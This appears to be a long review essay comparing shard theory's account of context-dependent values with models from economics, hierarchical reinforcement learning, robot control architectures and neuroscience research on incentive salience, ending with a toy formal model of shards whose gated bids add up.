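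These preferences over menus are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. So Pope and Turner's argument is sound for the utility functions they describe, but it does not rule out a function that subtracts utility for resisting temptation.

An older model, which the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, assumes that preferences change. The shopper does not want sweets now, but she knows she will want them in the aisle, so she avoids it. Strotz's model resembles shard theory more closely. Gul and Pesendorfer note that their model implies the same behavior as Strotz's in the extreme case where people always give in to temptation.

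The two approaches are hard to distinguish even when people sometimes resist temptation. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) let the strength of temptation be uncertain in both models. They prove that any preferences over menus that fit the version with temptation costs also fit a version with changing preferences. So we can't tell why the shopper avoids certain aisles just from knowing which ones she avoids.

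Researchers can learn more by also observing what people do when the temptation is available. The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* describe a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert with curiosity as the temptation. Participants chose whether to have access to an interesting story during a tedious task. About a quarter to a third preferred not to have access even though they expected to resist, and nearly all of those who got access anyway did resist. Their preference is more naturally explained by resisting being unpleasant than by fear of giving in, though a small perceived risk of giving in could still have motivated some of them.

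Shard theory could accommodate either result. Choices within the aisle would better distinguish it from Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Their shopper always maximizes u plus v, which gives a fixed ranking, so she could not choose toffee over fudge, fudge over mints and mints over toffee. Changing shard activations could produce such a cycle. A cycle would therefore count against their model, but its absence would not refute shard theory, since shards do not have to produce cycles.

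### Money today or tomorrow

Pope and Turner's next case involves two choices:

1. 500 dollars today or 505 dollars tomorrow
2. 500 dollars in 365 days or 505 dollars in 366 days

People tend to take the 500 dollars in the first choice and the 505 dollars in the second. This is inconsistent with exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Crawford (2012) explains in *Behavioural Economics* that an exponential discounter's willingness to wait cannot depend on when the delay occurs. An exponential discounter who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks.

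On the shard account, money available today activates shards that earlier immediate rewards strengthened. When both payments are a year away, neither activates those shards much, so a shard for getting more money has more influence on the choice.

The usual alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which people are more impatient about short delays than about long ones. In a common simplified version, every reward after today loses a fixed fraction of its value. If this fraction is a tenth and we ignore further discounting, 505 dollars tomorrow is worth 454.50, less than 500 today. If both payments are moved a year later, they are worth 454.50 and 450, so the person prefers the larger one. But if she could choose again on day 365, she would take the 500. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson) shows that such preferences give people a reason to restrict their own future choices,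 for example by holding savings that they cannot quickly spend.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a person therefore has a utility function at each moment, but their ranking of the same two payments changes as the payments get closer. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) instead uses a model with preferences that are consistent over time and attributes the reversal to temptation.

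An even simpler possible explanation is that the person believes any payment after today has a 2% chance of falling through. The 505 dollars tomorrow is then worth 494.90 on average, so she takes the 500 today. When both payments are about a year away, they carry the same risk, so she prefers the larger one. Her utility function stays the same, and she does not discount for delay.

The failure of exponential discounting is weak evidence for shards. Ericson and Laibson write that economists have moved from asking whether exponential discounting is accurate to which model best explains the deviations from it. They also point out that people can favor the present without being inconsistent over time or wanting to restrict their later choices.

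An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by changing the cues while keeping the delays and the risk fixed. For example, some participants could see the 500 dollars in cash on the table while others read about it on a screen. Hyperbolic discounting by itself predicts no difference, because the delay is the same. Shard theory predicts that participants who see the cash will be more impatient if seeing cash has often preceded rewards for them. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that visible cash is more tempting, but they would then need to explain how visibility affects temptation.

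### Framing

Different descriptions of the same options can also change people's choices. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that one program would save 200 people for certain, while another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second program had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same, but 78% of this group chose the gamble.

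Pope and Turner attribute framing effects to different wordings activating different shards. Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation relies on reference points. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Taking square roots gives a simple version of this:

- With everyone dead as the reference point, saving 200 people is worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2. The certain option wins.
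- With everyone alive as the reference point, losing 400 people is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3. The gamble wins.

The explanation based on reference points is more precise than the shard explanation, which does not specify in advance which shards "saved" and "die" will activate. But reference points do not explain every effect of a description. Pope and Turner mention that people hesitate to drink from a cup labeled "poison", even if they put the label there themselves. Reference points do not explain this hesitation, because the label does not turn a gain into a loss. A shard that learned to avoid things with such labels could explain it, since the shard could remain active even when the person knows the drink is safe.

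Researchers could compare the theories directly by varying a person's history with certain words while holding the reference point fixed. If a word acquired a framing effect only after being paired with rewards or punishments, this would support the shard explanation.

### Subagents with utility functions

A commenter objected that Turner's informal descriptions of shards made it hard to tell whether they really conflict with other theories. The commenter had read nothing that ruled out modeling shards as contextually activated subagents with utility functions.

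The snack example supports this objection. We could replace the shards with subagents for health, thrift and sweetness, each with a fixed ranking of the snacks. If each subagent took charge for the same pairs of snacks as the shard it replaced, the woman would make the same choices. Context would determine which subagent's utility function applied, but it wouldn't change the functions themselves. Whether shards are agents in any stronger sense depends on how they work internally.

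For simple shards, however, a utility function adds little. We could describe the baby's juice reflex by assigning 1 to reaching when she sees a pouch and 0 to keeping still, but we could describe the rock's behavior in the same way. A utility function is more useful for a shard that plans, because it can summarize how the shard responds to many predicted outcomes.

Turner agreed that shard theory needed more precision, and said this was why he had started studying the network that finds cheese in mazes. He also argued that an informal theory can still make testable predictions, and gave the example of his own prediction that the network would sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. His reply shows that the theory can guide research, but modeling the network as two subagents with utility functions might lead to the same prediction.

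### Utility as a yardstick

Turner accepts that agents may use utility functions. He regards utility as a measure that an agent creates for making its own decisions, and rejects the idea that the agent exists to maximize it.

He imagines someone with a shard for dogs and another for diamonds. The dog-shard makes her daydream about dogs at work, so she does worse in life and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. By the standards of both shards, she would do better to stop. If she could change how she makes decisions, her shards would favor a procedure that stopped them from interfering with each other, and a utility function could serve as a rule of thumb for this. The woman with the snacks could likewise settle on a ranking to avoid losing three cents each time around.

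On this view, an agent's existing shards also limit which utility function it will adopt. If the dog lover foresaw that maximizing some function would fill the universe with tiny, barely doglike objects, her shards would bid against adopting it. This protection depends on her foreseeing the result, and a commenter pointed out that shards might mistakenly choose a bad function.

Turner also doesn't expect the agent to need a single utility function for every situation. Working out consistent preferences takes effort, so it is most worthwhile for situations the agent expects to face. People disagree about whether shards would eventually merge into one utility function.

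## Options, skills and behavior modules

Engineers were building agents out of competing or cooperating parts long before Pope and Turner described shards. One commenter on their essay thought its language closely resembled that of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among whole courses of action, commonly called options, as well as single movements.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a combination of three things:

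- **An initiation set:** the situations in which the agent may start the option.
- **A policy:** the probabilities of the agent's movements while the option is running.
- **A termination condition:** the probability, in each situation, that the option stops there.

For example, an agent can start the option "open the door" only where there is a door. The option's policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. A single movement also counts as an option that always ends after one step.

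The child who likes juice could have a "fetch juice" option, a juice-shard or both:

| | "Fetch juice" option | Juice-shard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Available anywhere in the house, but something else has to select it | Becomes active when she sees or thinks of juice |
| Influence | Determines every movement: walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, take a pouch | Makes movements that lead to juice more probable |
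| End | Stops when she holds a pouch or finds the fridge empty | Has no stopping rule, but weakens when the context changes |

Suppose an adult calls her while she is walking to the kitchen. If a social shard bids for turning back, she becomes less likely to keep walking, even though the juice-shard is still active. If she were following an option instead, the call would change her behavior only if the option's policy or stopping rule depended on it.

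An initiation set also differs from a shard's context because it only determines the states in which an option is available. A higher-level policy then picks one of the available options. But options and shards both allow an agent's behavior to depend on more than its surroundings. As Sutton and colleagues note, an option for picking up an object and one for putting it down may call for different movements in the same situation.

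The agent can leave an option before it ends. At each step, it can compare the expected reward from continuing with the expected reward from choosing again, and switch if choosing again looks better. Sutton and colleagues prove that, if these estimates are correct, switching in this way never lowers the expected reward. In one test, an agent had to cross an area using seven options, each leading to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it completed each option it started and 474 when it could switch early, which let it cut corners. The shortest possible route took 425 steps.

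An agent that reconsiders its choice of option at every step may never follow one for more than a step. It then responds to new events about as quickly as an agent with shards. The more important difference is therefore that several shards can influence an agent's movement at the same time, while only one option at a time determines it.

### How to act and what to pursue

Options also have a different purpose, which is to speed up learning and planning. Sutton and colleagues show this with a grid of four rooms, where eight options took the agent to the hallways between the rooms. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of calculation with these options were enough to find the best route from every square, while two rounds with single movements covered only the squares within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the same options still helped, although the agent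 needed single movements to finish.

In another experiment, the agent learned the hallway options from separate rewards. Each option received 1 for reaching its own hallway and 0 for leaving the room another way. The agent would select such an option only when the hallway was on the way to its current goal, so this training did not give it a general desire for hallways. A value shard for hallways would favor plans that end in hallways even when the agent had no other reason to go there.

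An option can specify how to do something without making the agent want to do it. Shards and options can also work together, for example when a juice value shard bids for the "fetch juice" option. If the fridge were locked, that option would be useless, but the shard could still bid for asking an adult.

### Skills that nobody specified

Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone would supply the subgoals. Later methods let the agent find its own. One of them is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a set of skills without any reward for a task:

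1. The designer chooses how many skills there will be, say four, and the program picks one at random for each episode.
2. The policy receives the number of the skill, along with its view of the situation, and acts.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each situation the agent reaches and guesses which skill is running.
4. The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator gives the correct skill a higher probability.
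5. Training improves both networks, and the process repeats.

The main part of the reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where z is the skill, s is the situation, q is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill at the start. With four skills, p is 0.25. The reward is 1.28 if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, and 0 if it can only guess at random. The policy therefore earns most when each skill leads to situations that the others rarely reach. A further term encourages varied movements within each skill. In a simulated two-legged runner, the resulting skills included running forward, running backward and doing flips.

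If the discriminator can distinguish skills by tiny differences in posture, the agent has little reason to travel far. METRA, which Seohong Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by learning a map in which distances reflect how many steps separate two situations. It gives each skill a direction on this map and rewards the agent for moving that way. In 2024, Chongyi Zheng and colleagues argued that an approach closer to DIAYN's could explain most of METRA's success, and proposed a simpler method with similar performance.

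The option-critic method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, instead learns each option's policy and stopping rule together from the task's own reward. The designer still chooses the number of options. Without further incentives, the options often come to last only a single step, or one option takes over the whole task. At least in this design, training on a single reward does not reliably produce several lasting parts.

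Whether a DIAYN skill is a shard depends on the definition. It fits Udell's functional wording because it steers behavior, and Pope and Turner's historical wording because similar rewards strengthened the computations behind it. But the skill does not activate by itself when the agent meets something relevant. The program selects it at random during training, and afterwards a person or another policy has to do so. An agent could use the same skill for running to reach juice or to escape from a dog.

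Such a skill is therefore not a value shard. It could still be a simple shard or a subshard of a larger shard, because Pope and Turner's definition covers both knowing how to get juice and pursuing juice.

### Layers that override each other

Robot designers have also had to decide whether one part should take control or several should share it. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, describes a design called the subsumption architecture, in which higher layers can override lower ones. His robot had three layers:

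- The bottom layer moved the robot away from approaching objects and stopped it before a collision.
- The middle layer made it wander, with a new heading about every ten seconds.
- The top layer looked for open corridors and steered the robot along them.

A higher layer can suppress a signal in a lower one by replacing it with its own signal for a fixed time. For example, a heading from the middle layer replaces the bottom layer's command to move away from obstacles. The bottom layer keeps running, and its commands take effect again when the higher layer's signals stop. Brooks could therefore test each layer and leave it unchanged when he added the next.

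With only the bottom layer, the robot settled in an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination.

Brooks also noted that the importance of a robot's goals often depends on context. For a robot inspecting a railroad track, getting out of the way of a train matters much more than checking the last ten ties. Shard theory makes a similar point about people, but in Brooks's design an engineer decides in advance which signals can override which.

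His robot also combined influences on its movement instead of relying entirely on overriding. One module treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away, more strongly at short distances, and added up these forces. Another module combined the result with a pull toward the desired heading. When a sonar error placed a destination behind a wall, the push and pull could nearly cancel, and the robot stopped. A separate module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new corridor.

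### Adding forces and counting votes

Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, built robot control around this kind of addition. A motor schema is a simple behavior, such as moving to a goal or avoiding an obstacle, that produces an arrow representing a direction and speed for the robot. The robot adds the arrows and follows their sum, so several schemas can influence the same movement.

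Adding arrows can produce a bad compromise. Suppose a tree is straight ahead of the robot, and one schema steers left around it while another steers right with equal strength. The sideways parts of their arrows cancel, and the robot drives into the tree unless another schema prevents it.

Rosenblatt's *DAMN* (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, 1997) avoids this by having behaviors vote on possible actions. Each behavior votes for actions that satisfy its objectives and against those that do not (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*). For steering, each vote is a number from −1 to 1. A central arbiter multiplies each vote by its behavior's weight, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

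Here is an example in which avoiding obstacles has a weight of 0.75 and seeking the goal has a weight of 0.25:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 0.8 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Seek the goal | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.60 |

The robot goes right, although one behavior gave its highest vote to left and the other to straight. If the behavior with the larger weight had taken sole control, the robot would have gone left.

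This is very close to Pope and Turner's picture of shards bidding for and against plans. A separate module can change the weights during a mission, so a behavior's influence can depend on the situation. The behaviors also vary in sophistication, from ones that react quickly to nearby obstacles to ones that use a map to plan a route and vote more slowly. The main difference in choosing an action is that the arbiter always picks the one with the highest total, whereas a network that added the votes as logits would only make that action the most probable. Adding logits amounts to multiplying the behaviors' separate policies together and rescaling the result.

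### Modules with separate rewards

Rosenblatt's behaviors follow rules that engineers wrote, but modules can also learn how to rate actions. In the method that Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe, each module has its own reward function and runs its own reinforcement learning. It learns Q-values, which estimate how much of its own reward will follow if the agent takes a particular action now. An arbitrator adds the modules' Q-values and picks the action with the highest sum:

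$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

The modules have to predict the future correctly for this to work. Suppose one module is rewarded for juice and another for company. A child can go to the garden, where she will get 7 points of each, or to a crossroads, where she can take only one of two paths. One path leads to 10 points of juice and the other to 10 points of company. The garden is worth 14 points in total and the crossroads 10.

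If the modules use Q-learning, each calculates values as if the agent will later act to maximize that module's own reward. Both therefore give the crossroads a value of 10, the sum is 20, and the child makes the worse choice. Sarsa, another algorithm, instead learns from the actions the agent actually takes. If she takes the path to juice, the modules give the crossroads values of 10 and 0, and the arbitrator correctly favors the garden. Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa leads to the best policy for the agent as a whole, while separate Q-learning does not.

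A shard that plans could make a similar mistake if it bid for the crossroads without predicting how other shards would affect the next choice. But Q-decomposition doesn't model shards in general, because its modules rate actions by expected reward, whereas Pope and Turner's juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice. An agent with Q-decomposition also pursues the sum of fixed rewards, so it resembles an agent with a single utility function more than an agent whose priorities change with context.

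*Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff, 2016) uses several agents to solve a single agent's task, each focusing on a different aspect. More than one agent can have control at the same time, unlike in a traditional hierarchy. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) describes a method that learns from a single team reward how to divide the team's value among its members. This is closer to shard theory because separate parts learn from a shared reward, but the designer still decides who the team members are.

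### Which parts of the shard idea are older

| Component | Who draws the boundaries? | Exclusive or shared control? | What triggers activity? | Does it have its own reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | The designer, or training within limits the designer sets | Exclusive while it runs | A higher-level policy selects it | Sometimes, for reaching a subgoal |
| DIAYN skill | Training, but the designer sets the number | Exclusive | The number of the skill | Yes, for being distinguishable |
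| Subsumption layer | The designer | Exclusive over the signals it replaces | Signals from sensors and other modules | No |
| Motor schema | The designer | Shared | Sensor readings | No |
| Voting behavior | The designer | Shared | Sensor readings or maps, with adjustable weights | No |
| Q-decomposition module | The designer | Shared | It rates the actions at every step | Yes |
| Shard | Learning | Usually shared | Inputs inside the agent, including thoughts | No, it forms under the learner's common reward system |

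Another commenter complained that most of shard theory's true claims were already known, and that its new vocabulary made the earlier research harder to find. The complaint is largely fair when applied to the account of bidding. By the 1990s, robots had parts that supported and opposed actions, gained or lost influence as circumstances changed, and ranged from quick reactions to planning. Work on options had also shown how an agent could learn some of its parts from experience.

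The robots show that an agent made of such parts can work. But none of these systems shows that a learner develops such parts when nobody has built in separate modules or trained the network to keep them separate. Pope and Turner claim that ordinary reinforcement produces them in brains, and perhaps in artificial networks.

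## Incentive salience and cue-triggered wanting

Neuroscientists have their own account of the pull that Pope and Turner attribute to a donut shard. In the 1990s, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson named this pull incentive salience. It makes a reward, or a cue that predicts one, attractive and hard to ignore. Like a shard's influence, it depends on learning and context. But an experiment with salt-deprived rats suggests that a cue can acquire this pull even if no reward has ever strengthened the animal's approach to it.

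### Wanting and liking

The theory uses "liking" for the pleasure of receiving a reward and "wanting" for the motivation to pursue it. People usually want what they like, but Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that the brain produces the two separately. They conclude that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produces neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them, and may instead make rewards attractive.

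Researchers can measure liking and wanting separately in rats. A rat that likes a taste sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a rat that finds it disgusting gapes. Researchers measure wanting by how eagerly a rat approaches something or works for it.

The distinction is especially important for addiction. According to the theory, repeated drug use can leave dopamine systems overreactive for a long time. A drug cue may then trigger intense wanting in someone who neither gets nor expects much pleasure from the drug and has decided to quit. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes this cue-triggered wanting from ordinary wanting, which depends on what a person believes a reward will be like.

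The cue itself can also become attractive. *When cues take the wheel* (2026), a review of cue control in alcohol, eating, gambling and gaming disorders, describes two kinds of rodents. When a cue predicts food, "sign-trackers" approach the cue, while "goal-trackers" go to where the food will arrive. They behave differently despite identical experience with the cue and the food. This is a problem for anyone hoping to predict a learner's values from its reinforcement schedule alone, because they would also need to account for differences between learners.

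### Working harder when a cue appears

A cue can also increase an animal's effort to get a reward. The standard demonstration, Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, has three stages:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar.
2. In separate sessions, the rat learns that a sound predicts sugar, whatever it does.
3. The rat has the lever again, but no sugar arrives. The experimenter plays the sound from time to time and counts the presses.

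The rat typically presses more during the sound. Before this test, it had never pressed the lever with the sound playing, so the extra pressing cannot be a habit that the sound triggers. *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* uses the same three stages with people, who press buttons on a pictured slot machine for chocolate, crackers or candies.

A cue sometimes increases effort only for the reward it predicts, and sometimes for other rewards too. To tell these apart, *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons* (2025) gave rats two levers that had earned different rewards and compared presses on each while a noise or a clicker played.

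The effect also depends on how the animal learned to press a lever. In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, some mice had earned food by pressing a certain number of times, and others by pressing after a certain interval. After eight days of training with the cues, only the interval-trained mice pressed more when a cue appeared, and they did so on both levers. The researchers suggest that habits are more sensitive to such cues than goal-directed actions are.

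Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, made these bursts of pressing larger. The drug did not increase pressing between cues or during a cue that predicted nothing. The extra pressing also faded when the cue ended, after about 30 seconds, although the drug was still active, so it was contextually activated in a very literal sense.

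A cue's pull can even survive outcome devaluation. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) discuss an experiment in which Peter Holland trained rats extensively before devaluing a food. The cue for that food still made them press harder for it, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. Dayan and Berridge suggest that after long training, a cue may bring to mind something general like "tasty food" rather than a particular food. If so, a juice-shard might contain one subshard about apple juice and another about pleasant drinks in general.

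### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive after predicting only unpleasant experiences. (This Robinson is Mike Robinson, not Terry.) They trained 12 rats with three metal levers, each of which slid out of the wall with its own sound:

- The first lever predicted a squirt of water into the mouth that was as salty as the Dead Sea, about three times saltier than seawater.
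- The second predicted a squirt of sugar water.
- The third predicted nothing.

The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change.

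The rats tasted the salty water again only after this test, and they showed about 40 times as many signs of liking it as before. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted such salty water in the meantime.

The sample was small, but the change was large and specific to one lever. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped make a metal lever attractive to the rats, but this would not explain why they kept ignoring the third lever.

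The experiment does not separate wanting from liking, since most of the rats also licked their lips or paws in response to the salt lever. Dopamine's role is also uncertain. The brain regions that became active include dopamine neurons and areas they connect to, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite.

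Other experiments seem to conflict with this result, and Byrnes discusses the apparent conflict in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). When rats that have learned an action that produces salt become salt-deficient for the first time, they often do not perform the action more until they have tasted salt in that state. Dayan and Berridge consider two explanations. Learned actions may rely on memories of how good an outcome was, while cue-triggered wanting does not. Alternatively, the rat may be able to work out salt's new value in both cases but be less certain of it when choosing an action, so it follows an old habit until tasting salt removes the uncertainty.

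### A number for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a formula for how a change in the body could alter a cue's pull without new learning:

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The left side is the cue's incentive salience. On the right, r is the learned value of the reward the cue predicts, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body. The last term is the learned value of whatever comes later, which γ reduces to account for the delay. A κ of 1 means the body is in the same state as during training, a higher κ means a stronger appetite, and a κ between 0 and 1 means a weaker one.

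The model multiplies r by κ when a cue becomes more or less attractive, and adds the logarithm of κ to r when a cue changes from repulsive to attractive or the reverse.

For the salt lever, suppose that r is −1.3 and nothing of value comes later. These are the calculations:

- **Normal state:** κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the lever's value is −1.3 and the rat avoids it.
- **Salt deficiency:** κ rises to 5, which has a logarithm of 1.61. The value is now 0.31, so the rat approaches.

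A κ of 3 would give a value of −0.2, so the rat would still avoid the lever. Multiplying −1.3 by 5 would give −6.5, making the lever even more repulsive. A negative multiplier would make the lever attractive, but it would also reverse the ranking of several salty solutions, so the worst would rank as the best.

The multiplying version fits a different experiment, in which rats learned that a first cue was followed by a second, and then by sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, normally responded most to the first cue. Amphetamine immediately shifted their response toward the second cue, as did earlier doses that had sensitized the rats. The model predicts this shift because κ multiplies only the reward that comes next.

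The formula is less informative than it looks. The values in the example come from an illustrative simulation, not from measurements of κ in rats, and the choice between adding and multiplying depends on whether the cue's value changes sign. The modeler must also specify which cues κ applies to. A lever that predicted an equally unpleasant bitter taste could have the same learned value of −1.3, but salt deficiency should not make it attractive.

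Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rat must have learned that the lever predicts saltiness, not just that it predicts something bad. In their view, κ describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* replaces κ with a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. This can explain why salt is more rewarding when the body lacks it. But to approach the lever before tasting salt again, the rat would still have to connect the lever with that taste.

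### Does bodily state count as context?

Cues trigger both incentive salience and shards. Both vary in strength with a person's state and can oppose a considered judgment, as when a dieter reaches for a donut. But shards can also be plans or principles, such as the dieter's resolve to eat less, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat cue-triggered wanting as one mechanism alongside habits and deliberate planning. Incentive salience could therefore correspond to only some shards.

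The salt experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement produces motivations. Nothing had rewarded the rats for approaching the salt lever, and their only experience of its salty water had been unpleasant.

A defender of shard theory could reply that the state of the body is part of a shard's context. This fits the definition because signals about salt levels reach the brain's computations just as sights and sounds do. Pope and Turner describe a shard that is active only when a person is hungry. Rats use such signals. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When neither compartment held liquid, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and other rats preferred the water compartment. Reversing which rats were salt-deprived reversed their preferences.

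Context could explain why the rats in the lever experiment stopped avoiding the salt lever. The computation that made them retreat may have been active only when they had enough salt. But switching off that computation should have left them indifferent to the salt lever, as they were to the third lever, rather than drawn to it. Saying that salt deficiency activated an approach shard only redescribes the result unless we can explain where that shard came from. The shard might have generalized from the sugar lever, but then the third lever should have attracted the rats too.

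More plausibly, the rats learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and an innate mechanism makes that taste attractive when the body lacks salt. In the simplest version that Dayan and Berridge discuss, a cue partly activates the same sensory areas as the thing it predicts. The lever could then trigger the innate response before any salt arrived. Turner's argument about the genome allows for this innate response, because taste signals reach the brain by predictable routes.

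Shard theory already assumes that brains learn by prediction and contain hardwired circuits. In the theory, however, those circuits mainly reinforce other computations, while here they would help steer the rat directly. The rat's resulting approach fits Udell's functional definition of a shard but not Pope and Turner's historical one, because no reinforcement event produced it.

Shard theory can more easily explain the experiments in which rats had to taste salt again. In these experiments, an action became more likely only after the rat had experienced the reward in its new state, as one would expect if reinforcement had to strengthen the action in that context. A rat that found salt during each of several periods of salt deficiency might therefore develop a salt shard in the historical sense, in addition to its innate attraction to salt.

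### Choosing among competing bids

A rat cannot approach a lever and retreat from it at the same time, even when different parts of its brain favor each action. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* discusses the proposal that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, settle such conflicts by acting as a central switch between systems that need the same muscles, such as those for feeding and defense.

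The switch works by releasing movements that it otherwise holds back. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* describes the process in lampreys and mammals:

1. At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the brain's motor centers.
2. To start an action, neurons in the striatum, the input structure, inhibit a particular group of these output neurons.
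3. The motor center that this group was holding back becomes active, and the movement begins.

The lamprey's striatum could select the strongest bid in this way. The lamprey's basal ganglia have modules for basic functions such as locomotion, posture and eye movements, and mammals have more of these modules. According to *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, the basic circuit is virtually identical in lampreys and mammals, although their lineages separated about 500 million years ago.

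These findings make it plausible that a brain could arbitrate between shards, but they do not show that reinforcement created the competitors. A lamprey could use the same switch to choose between innate behaviors.

An arbiter that adds up bids, like the one in Rosenblatt's robots, can also select a different action from a switch that lets only the strongest bid through.

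## Formal models of shards that bid for actions

Pope and Turner did not specify whether shards' bids add up or whether only the strongest bid counts. In December 2022, Chan said that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in an agent. He did not know how to identify one in a neural network, or even in himself, which was one reason he doubted that shards were the right level of analysis. He recommended that shard theorists write down a formal model, even a toy one, to make their ideas easier to explain and study.

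Other readers had similar complaints. One critic wrote that shard theory was not even a hypothesis, and mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Another objected that nobody had explained how the theory's simplest shards, which follow rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", could develop into its most advanced ones, which have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other.

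Turner later said the theory had stalled partly because he burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew it, and he felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. Theoretical work also seemed less important to him until he had confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations, so he turned to experiments. He said he had some unpublished models and was writing pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan.

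### Adding up the bids

Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a simple model in words. In this model, shards are largely independent computations, and most are inactive at any given time. Each active shard produces high log probabilities for the actions it favors. The network's last layer adds these together, and a softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Lang did not know whether trained networks work this way.

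In symbols, the logit of action a in context s is

$$z(s,a)=\sum_i g_i(s)\,b_i(s,a)$$

where b is shard i's bid for the action and g is its gate, a number that represents how active the shard is. A negative bid counts against an action.

Suppose a baby can go for the juice or go to a friendly adult. Her juice-shard bids 3 for the juice and 0 for the adult, and her adult-shard bids 2 for the adult and 0 for the juice. The adult-shard's gate is 0.5.

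- **Juice visible:** the juice-shard's gate is 1. The logits are 3 for the juice and 1 for the adult, so she goes for the juice with a probability of 0.88.
- **Juice hidden:** the juice-shard's gate is 0.2. The logits are 0.6 and 1, so the probability falls to 0.40.

Her bids are the same in both cases, and only one gate changes. The model therefore captures the basic idea that context changes a shard's influence without changing what it favors. But behavior depends only on the gate multiplied by the bid, so many other pairs of gates and bids would fit the same choices.

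### Multiplying and averaging policies

Each shard has a policy of its own, which is what the agent would do if that shard were the only one and its gate were 1. Adding gated bids is the same as multiplying these policies together, because the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_i g_i(s)\,b_i(s,a)\Bigr)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(a\mid s)^{g_i(s)}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The juice-shard alone would give odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the juice. The adult-shard alone would give odds of 7.4 to 1 against it, but its gate of 0.5 reduces these to their square root, 2.7 to 1. Dividing 20 by 2.7 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for the juice, which is the same probability of 0.88.

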